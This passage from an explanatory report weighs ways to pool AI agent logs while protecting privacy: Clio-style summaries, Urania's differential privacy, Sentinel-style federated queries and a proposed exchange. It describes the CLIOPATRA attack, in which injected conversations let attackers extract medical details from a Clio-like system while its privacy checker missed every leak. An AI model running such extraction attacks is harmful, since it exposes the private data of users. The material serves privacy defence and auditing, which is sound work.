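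A company can improve on this by testing redaction on its own documents. The same study describes a tool for hiding race-related information from prosecutors, which at first leaked some in 30% of cases. After the researchers fixed the problems they found, the rate fell to 6.7%, though they measured this partly on the cases they had learned from.

Privacy Filter could also hide Anna's failure. In OpenAI's sample email, it replaces both the sender and the recipient with "[PRIVATE_PERSON]", so the retailer would need the consistent codes described earlier to tell people apart. The retailer would also have to remove the £100 refund limit another way, because none of the filter's eight categories covers business secrets. OpenAI warns that Privacy Filter is "not an anonymization tool".

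### Summaries and clusters

Anthropic's Clio, now called Anthropic Insights, shows readers descriptions of groups of conversations, but not the conversations themselves (Tamkin, McCain and colleagues, 2024). For Anna's run, a language model would write a summary without her name, such as "the user wants a refund for a damaged kettle". The software converts each summary into numbers that represent its meaning, groups similar summaries, and drops any group with too few conversations or accounts. A larger model then reads a sample from each remaining group and writes a title and a short description. Another model removes any descriptions that still contain private information.

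Tamkin and colleagues tested Clio's accuracy on 19,476 artificial conversations with known topics. It assigned 94% of them to the right broad category, but only 84% in a second set about harmful subjects. They also had a model rate 5,000 real conversations for privacy. Private information appeared in about 10% of the raw conversations, 1.5% of the summaries and none of the final descriptions. Running Clio on 100,000 conversations costs an estimated $49.

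These tests did not include a deliberate attempt to extract information. In *CLIOPATRA*, Annamalai, De Cristofaro and Kairouz (2026) built a local copy of Clio and attacked it by adding their own conversations. They knew the age, gender and one symptom of each person in a set of invented medical chats. With the most vulnerable models, they extracted the person's disease in 65% of cases and were almost always right when they gave an answer. With Claude models and 100,000 chats, they succeeded in 2% of cases, even though they knew five symptoms. The model that checks descriptions flagged none of the 163 leaks they tested it on.

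Anthropic's *Appendix to “Enabling independent research on how people use Claude”* (2026) calls this kind of attack possible but far too difficult to be worth the reward, because an attacker's conversations would have to be randomly sampled from a huge amount of traffic. Anthropic also gave a team at Imperial College London two weeks to try to identify users from published descriptions. The team identified nobody, though it linked one group to a popular open-source project. Annamalai and colleagues object that this audit did not cover their attack, and that outside researchers or their acquaintances might know enough about a study to carry out the attack.

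Anthropic is probably right that its own traffic is hard to attack, but a pool of shops' logs would be easier. Anyone can add to those logs by writing to a shop's refund agent, and the attack worked best on small datasets. An attacker would also gain less from shops' logs, unless the pool included hospitals or banks.

Clio's results depend heavily on the question. Anthropic warns that if researchers ask Claude to name a problem in every conversation, it will find one in each. A shop that asked "What did the agent do wrong?" would get a mistake for each of its 20,000 runs unless it allowed "nothing" as an answer.

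### Differential privacy and Urania

Differential privacy limits how much any single record can affect the published results. Suppose an analyst has two sets of logs that are identical except that one includes Anna's run. She analyses both with the same method, which adds random noise. The method is differentially private if, for every set of possible results E,

Pr(result in E, with Anna's run) ≤ e^ε × Pr(result in E, without it) + δ

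and the same holds with the two sets of logs swapped. The parameter ε (epsilon) sets the strength of the protection. If ε is 0.1, including Anna's run can make any result at most 11% more likely, apart from δ, a tiny allowance for exceptions. If ε is 1, it can make a result 2.7 times as likely, and if ε is 5, 148 times. A smaller ε requires more noise.

*Urania* (Liu, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) applies this guarantee to a system like Clio. Like Clio, Google's system summarises and groups conversations, but it adds noise when it chooses the centres of the groups and when it counts their members. It skips groups whose noisy size is below a minimum. For a sample of conversations in each remaining group, a language model picks up to five keywords from a fixed list of about 200, and Urania adds noise to the keyword counts. Another model then writes a description from the most common keywords,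 without seeing any conversation. The guarantee therefore holds even if a model fails to leave out names.

Differential privacy removes a lot of detail. At Urania's weakest privacy setting (total ε about 17), its descriptions covered 72% of the topics found by a version without differential privacy. At the strictest setting (total ε about 5), they covered 8%, and the number of groups fell from about 3,700 to 300. When a user asked whether the assistant spoke Russian, Urania put the conversation under "AI-Powered Applications and Open Source Technology". If Anna's run got a similarly vague label, no one could tell from it that a search tool needed fixing.

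Liu and colleagues also tried to detect whether the data included a particular sensitive conversation. They scored 0.53 against Urania and 0.58 against the version without differential privacy, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The difference is small, but the test was simple. Annamalai and colleagues' stronger attack was always right against their copy of Clio when it gave an answer. It was right only 15% to 51% of the time against Urania with ε at 25, a setting whose formal privacy guarantee is very weak.

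Urania's privacy guarantee covers individual conversations, not everything a person or company contributes. The retailer contributes 20,000 runs, so the guarantee does little to stop a reader from learning that the retailer's agent fails unusually often. An exchange would have to protect that information separately.

Google has used Urania on real data in *How are viral trends different from educational and commercial uses* (2026), which studies what Google's users ask an image generator to make. Other researchers are working on alternatives, and *SHIP* (2026) considers five methods with the same kind of guarantee.

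### Sending the question to the data

The FDA's Sentinel system monitors the safety of medicines without collecting patients' records in one place. Its 18 partners, mostly health plans, convert their records to a common format, and a coordinating centre checks them. To answer a question, the centre writes a program and sends it to the partners. Each partner runs it behind its own firewall and returns totals, which the centre combines. For *Use of Antidiabetic drugs during pregnancy among U.S. women with Livebirth deliveries*, 15 partners ran the same program and returned summary results. *Common data models and data standards for tabular health data* reports that Sentinel held 500.1 million patient identifiers between 2000 and 2024, though some people probably have more than one.

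A program run at each of the 100 shops could count the refunds where the name on the order differed from the name of the customer who wrote in. Clio and Urania could not do this from the conversation topics alone, because the count requires order records, which the shops have. Each shop would return only two numbers, such as 1 wrong refund and 20,000 runs.

Company totals add up exactly if every company uses the same definition. More complex statistics are harder to pool, and *Distributed Regression Analysis Application in Large Distributed Data Networks* lists human error, different software versions and network restrictions among the possible problems.

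Totals can also reveal details that a report leaves out. Anthropic's example is a group of 100 conversations in which 70% show low frustration and 29% medium. Even if the report omits the "high" category, a reader can work out that it contains one conversation. The shops would need to check their results before returning them and limit how many overlapping questions the centre could ask.

The main obstacle is preparation. The FDA launched Sentinel in May 2008, and according to *Integrating Real-World Evidence in the Regulatory Decision-Making Process*, the pilot became the full system only in February 2016. AI deployers don't yet have a finished common format for traces. However, customer-held monitoring is a partial model for searching logs where they are stored.

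### Why a minimum of 50 would hide all 20 cases

Clio's minimum group size protects people with unusual requests. Annamalai and colleagues give 50 conversations as an example. In a pool of 2,000,000 runs, a minimum of 50 would on average hide any failure rarer than one in 40,000, so readers would see none of the 20 wrong refunds. The shops could wait two and a half months to collect 50 cases, but by then many of the traces would have expired, and the model might have changed.

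A lower minimum wouldn't solve the problem, because Clio would probably group Anna's run with thousands of correct refunds, under a title like "refund requests for damaged kitchenware". The shops could instead have a model judge whether each run had failed, and group only the failures. But false alarms could far outnumber the real cases, as in misuse monitoring. If the model wrongly flagged one in every 1,000 good runs, it would add about 2,000 false alarms to the 20 real cases.

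Tamkin and colleagues acknowledge that Clio is "not useful for identifying rare" patterns, even very important ones. When Anthropic uses Clio to find misuse, it drops the minimum group sizes, and a few authorised employees can trace results back to individual accounts. Anthropic plans to raise the minimums substantially for outside researchers after the Imperial College audit, and the higher minimums will hide still more rare failures from them.

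If the shops already know which failure they are looking for, adding noise can protect the count and still leave it usable. With ε at 1, a central body could add noise with a typical error of about 1.4, so the published number would usually be between 17 and 23. If each shop instead added its own noise before sending its count, the shops wouldn't have to trust the central body with their true counts, but the 100 errors would combine to about 14, making the total hard to tell from zero. Cryptographic methods that reveal only the sum could help.

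Protected statistics work well for frequent failures, much better than for rare ones. If the agent misquotes the returns deadline once in 1,000 runs, the pool will contain 2,000 cases a month, enough to pass almost any minimum.

For rare and severe failures, somebody has to look at individual cases. The shops could start with a query, and the 18 or so that found a match would each know which run it was. They could then write a short report, like the retailer's four sentences about Anna, or let an investigator read the trace under supervision. Sentinel's partners also share individual records when a study needs them. In *Developing a PRogram to Educate and Sensitize Caregivers*, two health plans gave researchers de-identified patient data through a secure portal, under a formal agreement. Someone investigating the wrong refunds would read 20 traces and see the details of about 40 customers,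 whereas a central archive of raw logs would hold 2,000,000 runs.

### What an exchange would need

An exchange could start with a very small monthly submission from each shop.

| Field | Example | Problem without it |
|---|---|---|
| Failure category | Payment to the wrong person | Shops file the same failure under different names |
| Number of failures | 1 | |
| Total runs | 20,000 | Nobody can calculate a rate |
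| Runs checked for this failure | 20,000 | A shop that never looked seems to have a perfect agent |
| Versions of the model and the agent | `shop-model-0814`; agent 3.2 | Nobody can tell whether an update caused the failure |

The model version could be informative. Suppose half of the 2,000,000 runs used an older version, and all 20 wrong refunds came from the newer one. If both versions were equally likely to make the mistake, the chance of this would be about one in a million. A shop with only one wrong refund could not make this comparison from its own logs.

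The shops would also need an intermediary to combine the numbers without showing any shop's figures to its competitors, as MITRE does for airlines. The company that sells the refund agent would be a convenient choice, since it already deals with all 100 shops, but it would be reporting on its own product.

An outside auditor would check both the counting and the privacy protections. The auditor could place known wrong refunds in test accounts at a few shops and see how many reached the total. The auditor could also try to identify customers or shops from the published results, as the Imperial College team did with Claude users. Annamalai and colleagues argue that such an audit should assume an attacker has more access than seems practical, which is sensible for an exchange that plans to admit more researchers later.

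No pilot that pooled logs from real deployers in 2025 or 2026 seems to be public. Anthropic's *Enabling independent research on how people use Claude* (2026) describes the nearest example. Teams at Stanford, Oxford and the non-profit METR each designed a study of roughly 250,000 conversations from April and May 2026. They received descriptions and tallies of groups of conversations, but not the conversations themselves, and could publish findings inconvenient for Anthropic. Anthropic edited or removed less than 5% of the conversation groups in each study, mainly those that described how users got around its safeguards. The Stanford team found that users handed Claude a consequential task in more than half of the conversations.

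The pilot excluded all data from Anthropic's Team, Enterprise and API customers, so it contained nothing from agents like the retailer's. Anthropic also found the pilot slow and expensive to run, even with one company's data and one legal team. A pool of 100 shops would have to satisfy 100 legal teams, which is a good reason to start with monthly counts that contain no conversations to review.
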